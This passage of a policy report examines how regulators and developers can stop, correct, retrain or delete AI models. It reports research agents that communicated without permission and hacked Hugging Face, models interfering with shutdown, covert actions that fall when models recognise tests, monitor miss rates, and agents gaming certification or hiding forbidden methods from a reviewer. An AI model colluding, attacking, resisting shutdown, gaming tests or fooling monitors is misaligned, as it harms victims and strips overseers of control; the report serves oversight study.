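Once a model's weights are published, it is too late to prevent wide use. While the weights are private, protecting them from theft provides some of the control that people expect from a kill switch.

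### Shutdown features in chips

A control built into the chip could stop copies of a model that its developer cannot reach. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed AI chips that work only with a valid authorisation. Without it, the chip would not run any model, whether the user had bought, downloaded or stolen the weights.

Mark Nitzberg, who directs an AI research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, suggested a stricter version to Hall, in which each data-centre chip stops unless it receives a message every minute. A thief can block an order to stop by disconnecting a chip from the internet, but that would also cut off this "keep-alive" signal, so the chip would stop.

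The authority would have to choose how often chips renew their permission. If a licence lasts 30 days and the authority decides to withdraw it at a random moment, the chip runs for another 15 days on average. If chips instead need a new signal every minute, the average delay is 30 seconds, but a fault of a few minutes at the authority would stop every chip that depends on it, including those that serve hospitals.

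A milder control would limit how fast chips can exchange data. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists these interconnect limits alongside chip kill switches as possible controls in data centres. Training a very large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, so a limit could slow that training without affecting smaller jobs.

Castro (2024), in *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject “Kill Switches” For AI*, objected that such features would impose considerable costs on American chipmakers, make their products less competitive and raise the price of computing around the world. He added that users at home and abroad would worry that the US government could shut down their computers on its own authority. The export order of June 2026 has given foreign buyers more reason to worry about this. They might turn to suppliers whose chips have no switch,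 so the think tank's proposal would require countries with access to advanced chips to coordinate.

Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, argued in 2025 that hackers might find a way to use built-in kill switches. Nvidia had sales to protect, but the argument is sound, because one flaw could expose every chip with the same design. Existing versions of the technology would also need hardening against determined attempts to bypass them, and most of the chips that companies have already bought would lack the technology.

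The case for chip controls is strongest when weights have been stolen, because no one could otherwise stop the thief. The case is weak for an accident at a known company. Any response depends on someone noticing the accident, but the company can then stop the one agent within minutes, whereas disabling the chips it runs on would also stop everything else running on them.

### Detection in the Hugging Face attack

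In July 2026, OpenAI had full power to stop the agents that attacked Hugging Face. They were running on its own systems, in evaluations it had started. OpenAI began to stop them six days after the attack ended.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated without permission and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI's two published accounts, its technical report and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), give the dates of the company's response.

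| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | An alert leads responders to a hacking evaluation, but on-call staff advise that they need not stop it |
| 5–7 July | After an outage, OpenAI finds that someone has broken into an internal server, rebuilds it and resumes its evaluations |
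| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose model was behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July, 12:03 UTC | An alert reports unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems |
| 19 July, 17:37 UTC | OpenAI begins to stop the evaluation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and informs Hugging Face |
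| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI shuts down the family of research models |

The agents first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face at 04:38 UTC on 11 July. More than eight days later, OpenAI received the alert that finally made it act, and it began stopping the evaluation five and a half hours after that. Detection therefore took about 97% of the time between the first extraction and the first stop. A faster off switch could have saved at most five and a half hours, but agents used that time to gain administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

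The attack had faded before anyone at OpenAI understood it. According to Wijk and colleagues, by the morning of 12 July many of the agents, including those coordinating the others, had finished their runs, and the rest had found little that helped with their tasks. Hugging Face also removed the intruder from its systems, fixed the flaws that had let it in and replaced the affected credentials. A victim can take these steps without knowing who the attacker is, but it cannot stop the attacker from moving on to another target.

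In the week after the attack, officials would not have known whom to order to shut the model down. Feldgoise and colleagues note that officials would have to work out where an incident comes from, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, and who controls that measure. Neither the victim nor the developer could identify the source of this attack until 20 July.

OpenAI had earlier chances to act, but the leaders who handled the security incident on 5 July did not know what their colleagues had noticed in May. Stopping the evaluation on 27 June might not have prevented the attack, which came from runs that OpenAI started later. But an investigation then could have revealed that agents meant to work separately were working together.

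OpenAI has since changed what happens after an alert. An AI system monitors the reasoning that agents write out as they work and alerts staff if an agent appears to be doing something dangerous. Staff must then pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes, Axios reports. Previously, an evaluation continued until somebody decided to stop it. The new rule would have required the responders on 27 June to pause the run, because the alert was real. OpenAI is also working on tools that end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers the alert.

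OpenAI says its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The company made this estimate after learning what the agents had done, so it is weaker evidence about behaviour that nobody has seen before. Wijk and colleagues did not examine OpenAI's response or plans and could not confirm either.

Anthropic's results suggest how much such monitoring can miss. The company staged 40 simulated attacks on its own monitoring system and ran each ten times. The system caught 8 attacks every time, 12 some of the time and 20 never. Anthropic designed these attacks to be difficult, so the results do not show how often its monitoring misses ordinary misbehaviour.

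### Safe states and fallbacks

Stopping a system can do harm. If a hospital uses AI to decide which emergency patients doctors should see first, switching it off leaves the waiting patients unranked. Software that balances an electricity grid is even harder to stop, because supply and demand have to match at every moment. A safe state is one that a system can remain in after it stops without causing further damage. A lift can reach a safe state by stopping at the nearest floor and opening its doors, but the grid may have none until something else takes over the balancing.

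Stopping the bank's payment agent may not cancel a payment instruction it has already sent to another system, as Gulf News points out. The bank would have to check whether each payment was complete, pending or still possible to stop. For this agent, a safe state might mean accepting no new loans, finishing or cancelling each payment in progress, and giving staff a list.

A fallback can be another supplier's model, an older version, conventional software or people, and any of these can fail. Two suppliers may rely on the same underlying model, in which case both would stop at once. People can take over only if the bank still employs enough of them and they have kept in practice. Suppose the bank receives 2,000 applications a week and its staff can assess 500. An 18-day shutdown, as long as the restrictions on Anthropic's models in June, would leave about 3,900 applicants waiting.

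When an AI service is suspended, the customer usually bears the loss. Under Anthropic's standard terms, quoted by Mondaq, Anthropic can suspend a service that the law prohibits and is not liable for any resulting losses. Small companies may be most exposed because they are more likely to depend on a single model. A security executive quoted by ITPro advised companies to begin by listing where they use AI, which suppliers each process depends on, and what data and systems the models connect to.

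Fallbacks also make a shutdown easier to justify. In the payment network example, an official needed a 12% risk of an attack to justify a shutdown that cost $0.6 billion. If fallbacks halve the cost, a 6% risk is enough. A regulator that wants a credible power to stop a hospital's AI system should therefore make sure the hospital can work without that system.

### Kill functions in financial trading

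Financial regulators have required kill functions for years. Article 12 of the EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to be able to immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders, at any or all of the trading venues they use. Firms must also know which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order. A companion regulation requires the venues to have a kill function too, so an exchange can act if the firm does not.

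The rule is easier to follow than a general duty to shut down AI, because it specifies exactly what must stop. An unexecuted order is a record on an exchange, and cancelling it leaves nothing running. The duty to identify the source of each order also addresses the problem that delayed everyone in July. But the function cannot undo executed trades.

Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes on 1 August 2012, after installing new software on only seven of its eight order-routing servers. When markets opened, old code on the eighth server kept sending orders to the market for customer orders that had already been filled. It turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million orders to the market.

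The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, later found that Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error before trading began. The emails were not formal alerts, and nobody acted on them. The engineers then removed the new software from the other seven servers, which activated the old code there too.

A button to cancel unexecuted orders would not have been enough to save Knight, because its servers were sending nearly 1,500 new orders every second. Staff would also have had to block new orders before looking for the cause. Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, which would be quick for many kinds of incident, Knight could have lost about $300 million before anyone had to act. A system that trades this fast needs an automatic limit on losses.

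### The off-switch game

Everything so far assumes that the system leaves its off switch alone. In tests by the nonprofit Palisade Research and others, some models have interfered with instructions to shut down. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell had already asked when a machine would have a reason to let people switch it off.

In the off-switch game, a robot is considering an action but does not know whether the human it works for would want it. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or tell the human its plan and wait. If it waits, the human can let it go ahead or switch it off.

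Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2, and switching off is worth 0.

- If the robot acts at once, the expected value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4.
- If it switches itself off, the value is 0.
- If it waits and the human always decides correctly, the good action goes ahead and the bad one does not, so the expected value is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

Waiting is worth twice as much as acting because the human has information the robot lacks. A robot that shares the human's goals but is uncertain what they are therefore has its own incentive to leave the switch working.

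Real people make mistakes. Suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability ε, whether the action is good or bad. The robot then gets the good result less often and sometimes the bad one too, so waiting is worth

0.8 × 10 × (1 − ε) − 0.2 × 20 × ε = 8 − 12ε

Waiting is worth more than 4 only while the human's error rate, ε, is below one third. If she is wrong 40% of the time, waiting is worth 3.2, and the robot does better by ignoring her.

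More generally, let p be the probability that the action is good, G the gain if it is, and L the loss if it is not. If acting has a positive expected value, waiting is better when

ε < (1 − p)L / (pG + (1 − p)L)

The table keeps the same gain and loss but makes the robot more confident.

| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting for a perfect human | Waiting is better if the human errs less than |
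|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% of the time |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% of the time |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% of the time |

A robot that is 99% sure that its action is right would ignore a human who is wrong 5% of the time. That might be sensible if its confidence is justified, but the argument for leaving the off switch working then applies only while the robot remains uncertain.

Ryan Carey, an AI safety researcher, raised the main objection in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018). The robot defers because it expects to learn something about what is valuable from the human's decision, and a programming error can remove that expectation. Suppose acting has an 80% chance of an outcome worth 10 and a 20% chance of one worth −20, but the designers mistakenly make the robot count the bad outcome as +1. The robot then calculates that acting is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 8.2. It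 values waiting at only 8, because the human would block the bad outcome, which the robot counts as slightly good. The robot therefore acts, although the true value of acting is still 4.

This is a serious objection, because people need an off switch most when the designers have made a mistake. Carey argued for systems that obey a shutdown command as long as one small, carefully checked component works, even if the rest of the design is wrong. The game still helps explain why certainty about goals is dangerous, but it does not show how to build a reliable switch.

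### Agents with no reason to resist

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed a different approach in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025). He would train agents to have preferences only between courses of events that last equally long. Such an agent would prefer doing good work for an hour to doing bad work for an hour, but would have no preference between running for an hour and running for a day. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, it would choose its actions as if the chance of an early shutdown did not matter.

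Suppose the bank's payment agent does work worth 5 if the bank shuts it down at noon and 10 if it runs all day, and the two outcomes are equally likely. Spending some effort on blocking the shutdown would raise its chance of running all day to 90%, but reduce the value of its work by 1 either way.

| | Shut down at noon | Runs all day | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not resist | 5 | 10 | 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 10 = 7.5 |
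| Resists | 4 | 9 | 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.5 |

An agent that maximises expected value resists, because resisting has an expected value of 8.5 and not resisting has 7.5. Thornley's agent compares the columns separately. Resisting gives it 4 instead of 5 in one column and 9 instead of 10 in the other, so it has no reason to resist, however much longer resisting would keep it running. Unlike the robot in the off-switch game, it doesn't need to be uncertain about its goals or to trust the human's judgement.

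The proposal depends on resistance making the agent's work less valuable. If the agent could block the shutdown by taking over extra computers, and those computers also raised the value of its work to 6 by noon and 12 by evening, it would take them over for the sake of the work. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to score well on their tasks, so not caring how long they ran might not have stopped them.

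Developers would also have to train these preferences into a real model and check that the training had worked. In 2024 Thornley and colleagues trained small agents to collect coins in simple simulated grids, using a reward that discouraged them from repeatedly choosing runs of the same length. The agents learned to collect coins effectively while varying how long they ran. They were far simpler than a model that can break into another company's servers, so the result is evidence that the training method can work, but not that it would work on a frontier model.

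## Orders to correct, retrain or delete a model

Switching off a faulty model also takes away whatever it did well. A regulator that finds the credit model unfair to parents may prefer to make the software company fix it, so that the bank can keep using it. Such fixes differ greatly in cost and in how much of the fault they remove, though people tend to call them all "retraining".

### Six remedies

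The costs and times below are rough, because they depend on the size of the model and on how much testing a change needs.

| Remedy | What the developer does | Cost and time | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | Adds software around the model that blocks or redirects some requests or answers | Low; days to weeks | The fault itself, for anyone who can run the model without the filter |
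| Fine-tuning | Trains the existing model further on new examples | Low to moderate; hours to weeks, much of it testing | Most of what the model learned before, and perhaps the fault in situations that the examples don't cover |
| Rollback | Replaces the model with an earlier version | Low; minutes to days | The earlier version's own faults |
| Unlearning | Changes the model to remove the influence of particular data | Low to moderate; hours to weeks | Often some of what the model learned from the data |
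| Training again | Starts from scratch without the unwanted data | Modest for a small model, over $100 million for some frontier models; weeks to months | Any fault that the remaining data also teach |
| Deletion | Erases the weights | Little work, but the company loses its investment | Copies elsewhere, and other models trained on the deleted model's answers |

The classifier that Anthropic added before Fable 5 returned was a filter, so the model itself kept its ability to exploit software flaws. A filter for the credit model could send every rejected applicant with a career break to a loan officer.

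Rollback can fix a fault introduced by an update, provided that the company kept the previous version and other software still works with it. It would not help with the credit model, which learned its fault from old loan files during its original training. Retraining it without the data on career breaks might not help either, since pension records could still reveal those breaks.

Under the strict standard for unlearning, the resulting model should be indistinguishable from one that never saw the data. *Machine Unlearning* (2021), by Bourtoule and colleagues, describes a way to meet this standard. A developer could split its training data into 20 parts, train a separate model on each and combine their answers. To remove one person's file, it would retrain only the model that had used it, which takes about a twentieth of the computation of retraining them all. But the developer has to plan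 for this before training, and the combined models may be less accurate than a single model. Most unlearning methods for large language models are less strict and train a finished model to stop producing the unwanted material, which may hide the knowledge without removing it.

### What a correction order has to specify

A shutdown order needs only a scope. Once a bank knows which customers and functions the order covers, it can obey, and an inspector can check whether the model is still scoring those customers. A correction order needs a target, a test and a deadline, because if the order only says to "remove the bias", neither the bank nor the inspector can tell when the work is finished. Article 58 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows for this by letting an authority order a company to comply "in a specified manner and within a specified period".

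For the credit model, the order might give the company until 31 March to bring the approval rate for applicants with career breaks within two percentage points of the rate for others with the same repayment record. The regulator could test this by having the model score old applications that the company had not used in training.

The size of the test matters. If about 70% of each group gets approval, the number of applicants the regulator needs from each group is roughly

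n = 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 × (1.96 / m)²

where m is the margin of error on the gap, at the usual 95% confidence. With 1,000 applicants per group, the margin is about four points, so a model with no gap could easily fail the test and one with a gap of five points could pass. A margin of two points takes about 4,000 applicants per group, and a margin of one point takes about 16,000. A small bank may not have that many old files from people who took career breaks.

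If the order sets only one target, the company could close the gap by rejecting more of the other applicants or by approving parents who will be unable to repay. The order should therefore also limit how much worse the model may become at predicting repayment. It should specify interim measures, such as having loan officers review the affected rejections, and whether the bank must stop using the model if it fails the test at the deadline.

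An order that names one version of a model may be out of date by the time it is issued. Canadian privacy regulators began investigating ChatGPT in May 2023 and published their findings three years later. According to Mondaq's *Canadian Privacy Regulators Publish Findings And Guidance On OpenAI Privacy Compliance*, they found that OpenAI had broken privacy law in developing GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI had released several newer models by then, and the regulators made recommendations for future technology. A correction order should therefore cover later versions too, or the company can comply by replacing the model with another that has the same fault.

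### Orders to delete models

The US Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, has ordered companies to delete models as part of settlements over misused data. Everalbum, a photo-storage company, had used its users' pictures to develop facial recognition. Its 2021 settlement required it to delete any models it had built "in whole or in part" with users' biometric data, according to the law firm Skadden (2021).

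Akin Gump's *FTC Requires Company to Delete Proprietary Algorithm* reports that Rohit Chopra, then a commissioner, called the order for Everalbum to delete its model a "course correction". In earlier cases, including one against Google and YouTube over children's data, the FTC had let companies keep what they built. Had Everalbum been required to delete only the photos, it would have kept most of what it gained from using them. In the compliance condition, losing the model adds its value to the sanction, F.

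The words "in whole or in part" make the remedy strict. Suppose the software company had trained the credit model on a million loan files and had obtained 2,000 of them unlawfully. Under an order like Everalbum's, it would have to delete the whole model because of 0.2% of its data. The threat of such an order gives companies a strong reason to check data before training, but losing the model could hurt the company far more than the unlawful use of the files hurt anyone.

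In 2022 the FTC reached a similar settlement with WW, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo, over a weight-loss app that collected children's data without their parents' permission. The companies had to delete the data and any algorithms derived from it, and pay $1.5 million.

The case against Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, concerned harm to customers as well as the origin of the data. The FTC alleged that the chain's facial recognition system had produced thousands of false matches with suspected shoplifters, and that staff had followed, searched and publicly accused innocent customers. False matches were more likely in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group. Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before using it.

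The proposed order of December 2023 banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. It required the company to delete the images and the algorithms developed from them, and to tell third parties to do the same. It also required Rite Aid to stop using any other automated biometric system whose risks to consumers it could not control, and its chief executive to certify compliance each year. A certificate is weaker evidence than a test, but it is hard to prove that no copy of a file exists, and an executive who signs a false one risks personal liability.

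South Korea has ordered the deletion of a model much like the bank's. Alipay, a Chinese payment company, had built it to score customers on whether they would have enough money to cover their purchases in Apple's App Store. The country's Personal Information Protection Commission found that the payment app Kakao Pay had supplied the data without proper consent (PIPC, 2025). Kakao Pay sent records on about 40 million users, including Android users. The commission fined Kakao Pay and Apple, and ordered Alipay to destroy the model to address the "root cause".

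*Customer Data Leaked from Alipay* (Sung, 2026) reports that a Seoul court upheld the sanctions on Kakao Pay in June 2026. The court found that users had consented to identity checks and billing but not to scoring. Alipay did not bring the case, so the ruling supports the reasoning behind the deletion order but did not directly test the order.

### The FTC's retreat from deletion

The FTC appears to be giving up deletion orders. In March 2026 it settled with the dating site OkCupid, which had given users' photos to the AI company Clarifai in 2014 to train facial recognition models. The settlement required no deletion. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) reports that, on the day the FTC announced the settlement, Commissioner Mark Meador said people regard deleting data and algorithms as one of "the more extreme measures". He added that all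 options remained available and that a remedy must solve the problem.

The settlement also requires a compliance report under penalty of perjury and ten years of record-keeping, and it has a term of 20 years, according to ArentFox Schiff's *FTC’s OkCupid/Match Case Signals Return to Section 5 Deception Complaints*. These duties help the FTC catch OkCupid if it misleads users again, but they don't affect a model that another company has already trained.

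Clarifai deleted its models anyway, although the FTC had not accused it of wrongdoing. Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) reports that Clarifai told the FTC on 7 April that it had deleted three million photos, and nine days later told Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, that it had also deleted the models trained on them. Publicity and political pressure may have been enough to prompt the deletion, but it came about twelve years after the transfer, and Clarifai did not say how long it had used the models.

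The retreat reflects a policy change under President Trump. In July 2025 his AI Action Plan directed the FTC to review earlier orders and seek to change any that "unduly burden AI innovation". As a result, in December 2025 the commission set aside an order that had barred a company called Rytr from offering an AI tool for writing customer reviews, according to *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026). The commission concluded that the possibility of users writing fake reviews did not show that Rytr had broken the law. The recent AI cases DiResta discusses mostly concern false advertising, and none required a company to delete a model.

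The Rytr reversal is defensible, because an order should rest on a breach of the law. But it also shows that the agency can end a settlement meant to last for years if it changes its mind.

An FTC proposal from July 2026 could complicate corrections. It would treat a company as deceptive for steering a model's answers towards undisclosed aims that users would not expect. A developer that retrains a chatbot to satisfy another regulator might then have to tell users clearly what it changed. DiResta notes that a line in the terms of service would not be enough.

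### European powers and the ChatGPT case

European data protection authorities have broader powers than the FTC used in these cases. Under Article 58 of the GDPR, they can limit or ban a company's use of personal data, or order the company to correct that use or erase the data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings the national authorities together, explained how this applies to AI in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024).

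If a developer has trained a model on unlawfully processed data, an authority can order it to erase that part of the dataset. If this is not possible, the authority can order it to erase the whole dataset, the model or both, provided that this is proportionate. The authority may consider the risk to the people concerned, the gravity of the breach, the amount of data, whether the measure is technically and financially feasible, and whether retraining would remedy the breach. In the example of the 2,000 loan files, a European authority would probably order the developer to erase those files and retrain the model rather than delete it.

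The bank would have its own responsibility. An authority should ask whether a deployer such as the bank checked where the model's data came from, especially if a regulator or court has already found a breach. An order against the software company could therefore quickly affect every bank that uses the model.

Anonymous models are an important exception. If a developer can show that running its model involves no personal data, the EDPB considers that the GDPR does not apply to running it, even if the training was unlawful. The authority can still act against the training, but a developer that trains a model unlawfully and then makes it anonymous may have a good argument for keeping it.

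In 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, used a temporary stop to obtain corrections from OpenAI. On 20 March a data breach let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. The Garante opened its case ten days later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine*, and ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. OpenAI blocked access from Italy.

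In April the Garante listed its conditions for lifting the order, including a clearer privacy notice, an age check, a way to object to the use of personal data for training, and a way to have false personal information corrected or erased. OpenAI made enough changes for the service to return on 28 April. It told the Garante that it could not yet correct false information in the model's answers, and offered erasure instead.

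The stop worked quickly because OpenAI lost users every day ChatGPT was offline, and it could cheaply change the forms, notices and settings around the model without retraining it. If the Garante had insisted on a new model trained without Italians' data, ChatGPT would probably have stayed offline for far longer, or OpenAI might have left Italy.

The attempt to punish OpenAI took longer and failed. In December 2024 the Garante announced a €15 million fine for training ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis, and for transparency failures, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024). A Rome court suspended the decision three months later, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), and annulled it on 18 March 2026. The annulment also removed OpenAI's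 duty to run a public information campaign, according to WSGR's *OpenAI Prevails in Landmark Italian AI and GDPR Enforcement Case* (2026), an announcement by OpenAI's lawyers.

The court held that Italy lacked jurisdiction, PPC Land reports, but did not clear OpenAI of the alleged breaches. OpenAI had no EU establishment at the time of the breach, but it had set one up in Ireland before the Garante decided on the fine, and the GDPR generally puts the authority of a company's EU home country in charge of cross-border cases. In an emergency, another national authority can still impose measures on its own territory for up to three months. A stop like the one Italy ordered in 2023 therefore remains possible, but only if the case is truly urgent.

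The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commission's Office, has obtained changes without formal orders. In November 2026 it announced that ten large developers, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had made or promised improvements after it examined their practices. It is monitoring their progress. TLT's *ICO Secures Data Protection Improvements From Leading AI Developers* (2026) lists better privacy policies and evidence that training methods are effective among the commitments. These changes may make the next model more lawful, but revising a privacy policy does not alter a model already in use.

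### What affected people can demand

An applicant whom a credit model unfairly rejects can usually demand a new decision, but not a change to the model. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts significant decisions that a machine makes alone. Where the law allows such a decision, the applicant can generally give their side, contest the result and have a person review it. In 2023 the EU's highest court held that producing a credit score can count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on the score, so a bank cannot necessarily avoid these duties by adding a loan officer who always follows it.

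If the review succeeds, the applicant gets her loan, but the model is not changed and can still reject the next parent who applies. The Platform Work Directive gives workers on digital platforms somewhat more protection because it can require a change to the software.

People can also ask a company to erase personal data that it processed unlawfully. Only those whose data the company holds have this right, and they may not be the people the model harms. The rejected parent may never have appeared in the old loan files. Even if she had, removing one file from a million would leave the pattern intact.

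Group action is more likely to change the model. An EU directive on representative actions lets consumer organisations ask a court to stop breaches of the GDPR or the AI Act that harm consumers. If a court barred the bank from using the model until it treated parents fairly, the software company would probably retrain it. There are good reasons not to let each applicant force changes to the model. Their demands could conflict, and a correction that helps one group may harm another. But without a regulator or an organisation willing to sue, people who see only individual complaints may never ask for the wider fix.

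### Evidence from unlearning

A regulator that orders unlearning needs to know whether the knowledge has been removed or only suppressed. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), Che, Casper and colleagues tried to recover hazardous knowledge from language models that had undergone unlearning to remove it. They used both prompts designed to elicit the knowledge and changes to the models themselves. They could undo leading unlearning methods within 16 steps of fine-tuning, each a single update to the model's weights.

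Leaving the data out from the start seems to work better. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with about seven billion weights on text filtered to remove material relevant to biological weapons. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such material. The two experiments used different models and tests, so their numbers are not directly comparable. The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone included it in a prompt.

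What a regulator should accept depends on who holds the weights. If OpenAI runs a model on its own servers and controls any further training, users cannot simply reverse the unlearning, and it may be enough that prompts no longer retrieve the material. For an open-weight model, the regulator should assume somebody will try the 16 steps, and would have to test the model after such an attack. Any copies published before the correction would still contain the material.

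### Evidence from corrective training

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, the evaluator now working inside the company, trained two OpenAI models to reduce covert behaviour, such as lying about a task or secretly breaking a rule. The training taught the models to recall and reason about a set of rules against such behaviour before acting. Across 26 evaluations covering more than 180 simulated situations, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for the smaller o4-mini.

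At the 0.4% rate found in these difficult tests, a model carrying out a million tasks a day would act covertly 4,000 times a day. Ordinary tasks may give it far fewer reasons to do so, but a regulator would need a very large number of tests to confirm a much lower rate. After 1,000 tests with no covert action, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 0.01% would take about 30,000 such tests.

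A more awkward result was that the trained models more often recognised that someone was testing them. The researchers also found that such awareness itself reduced covert actions, so some of the improvement may be limited to tests. Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test and acts covertly 5% of the time otherwise. If a is the share of tests it recognises, the measured rate is

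(1 − a) × 5%

| Share of tests the model recognises | Measured rate | Rate when it sees no test |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 5% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 5% |

The regulator would see an eightfold improvement even though the model behaved no better in real use. These figures are invented, and the researchers' results do not imply that none of the improvement they found was real. But a regulator should compare test results with records of real use and check whether training has made the model better at recognising tests.

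The Anthropic study *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports an effort to automate the search for corrections. Teams of five AI agents, each running on Claude Opus 4.8, proposed training methods for small open-weight models to correct ten known faults, including deception, invented facts, social bias and leaks of private information. Each attempt had about 30 minutes on one chip, and the teams could work for up to 48 hours.

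For each test, the researchers measured how much of the distance to a perfect score a method had closed:

(score after − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

If a model told the truth in 60% of cases before training and 90% afterwards, the method closed 30 of the 40 percentage points between 60% and 100%, or 75% of the gap. The researchers combined the results of three to five tests with a geometric mean, which multiplies the results before taking the root. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third would have an ordinary average of 60% but a geometric mean of zero. A regulator could use the same formula to stop a developer from offsetting one uncorrected fault with progress on others.

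For each fault, the best-ranked method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. The methods they selected still helped on models up to 4.7 times larger, and in almost all comparisons using simulated conversations. But when the agents targeted only one test, the improvement did not generalise. An order that names a single published test would therefore be a poor guarantee that the fault had been corrected. The regulator should use several tests and keep at least one secret.

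The complete system reduced sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken beliefs, but closed only 23.3% of the gap to a perfect score in one comparison and 29.4% in another. The order would have to specify whether that is enough.

Chen and colleagues also tried the approach on a more powerful model. In about 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions on an early version of Opus 4.8 that lacked most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. The best solution used around 2,400 examples and scored 65% on a test covering all ten faults, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. A fix can therefore be quick and require little data, at least when good tests already exist. A one-year deadline for such a correction might be too generous, though the developer would also need time to check for side effects.

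Developers could game the certification, as some of the agents did. The researchers found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. If a model that should fail has a 10% chance of passing by luck, submitting it ten times gives it about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of passing at least once. A regulator should therefore limit resubmissions or require the final version to pass a fresh test. Other agents made training data that imitated the tests, or tried to disguise forbidden methods from the AI system that reviewed their plans.

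The study checked only that the models kept their abilities in mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions, so it could have missed damage to other abilities. It also did not test whether the corrections survive extensive further training on other tasks. A certificate should therefore cover a particular version of a model, and the developer should repeat the test after any major update. The researchers limit their claim to faults that people can already measure.

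### Approval before retraining

In medicine, regulators treat retraining itself as a risk. Suppose a developer retrains software that looks for bleeding in brain scans so that it works better with a new scanner. The update might make the software miss bleeding in images from older scanners. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, generally requires manufacturers to file a new submission before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness.

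That rule protects patients from bad updates but also delays good ones. In 2022 Congress let the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new submission each time. FDA guidance asks for three things in such a plan:

- a description of the planned changes, such as retraining on images from new scanners
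- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing the update, including the results it must achieve
- an assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the manufacturer will control the risks

For the brain-scan software, the protocol might require each update to detect at least 95% of bleeds on every type of scanner. An update that detected 98% overall but only 90% on one type would fail, and the old version would stay in use. The manufacturer would need a new submission to make the software detect tumours as well, because the plan must keep the device within its intended use.

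Such a plan contains two things a correction order needs, a target and a test, and the manufacturer agrees to them before anything goes wrong. But it can cover only changes that somebody foresaw, so it would not help if doctors discovered a fault whose correction fell outside the plan.

In that case, waiting for approval can do harm. Suppose a faulty version misses 20 bleeds a month that a corrected one would find, and approval takes three months. Waiting would mean 60 missed bleeds. If the hospital instead installs the update immediately, and there is a 10% chance that it has a new fault that causes 500 missed bleeds before anyone notices, the expected number of missed bleeds is 50. On these invented figures, installing the update immediately is slightly better, but waiting is better if the chance of a new fault is above 12%. Having a doctor review every scan in the meantime could be safer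 than either.

Similarly, under the AI Act, a developer that substantially changes a high-risk system generally has to reassess its compliance, unless it planned and documented the change in the original assessment. When these duties apply, the software company could plan in that assessment to retrain the credit model on newer loan files. If a regulator later orders a correction the company did not plan for, it may have to repeat the assessment before its banks can use the corrected model, so the regulator's deadline should allow time for that.

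## Penalties, appeals and protection against misuse

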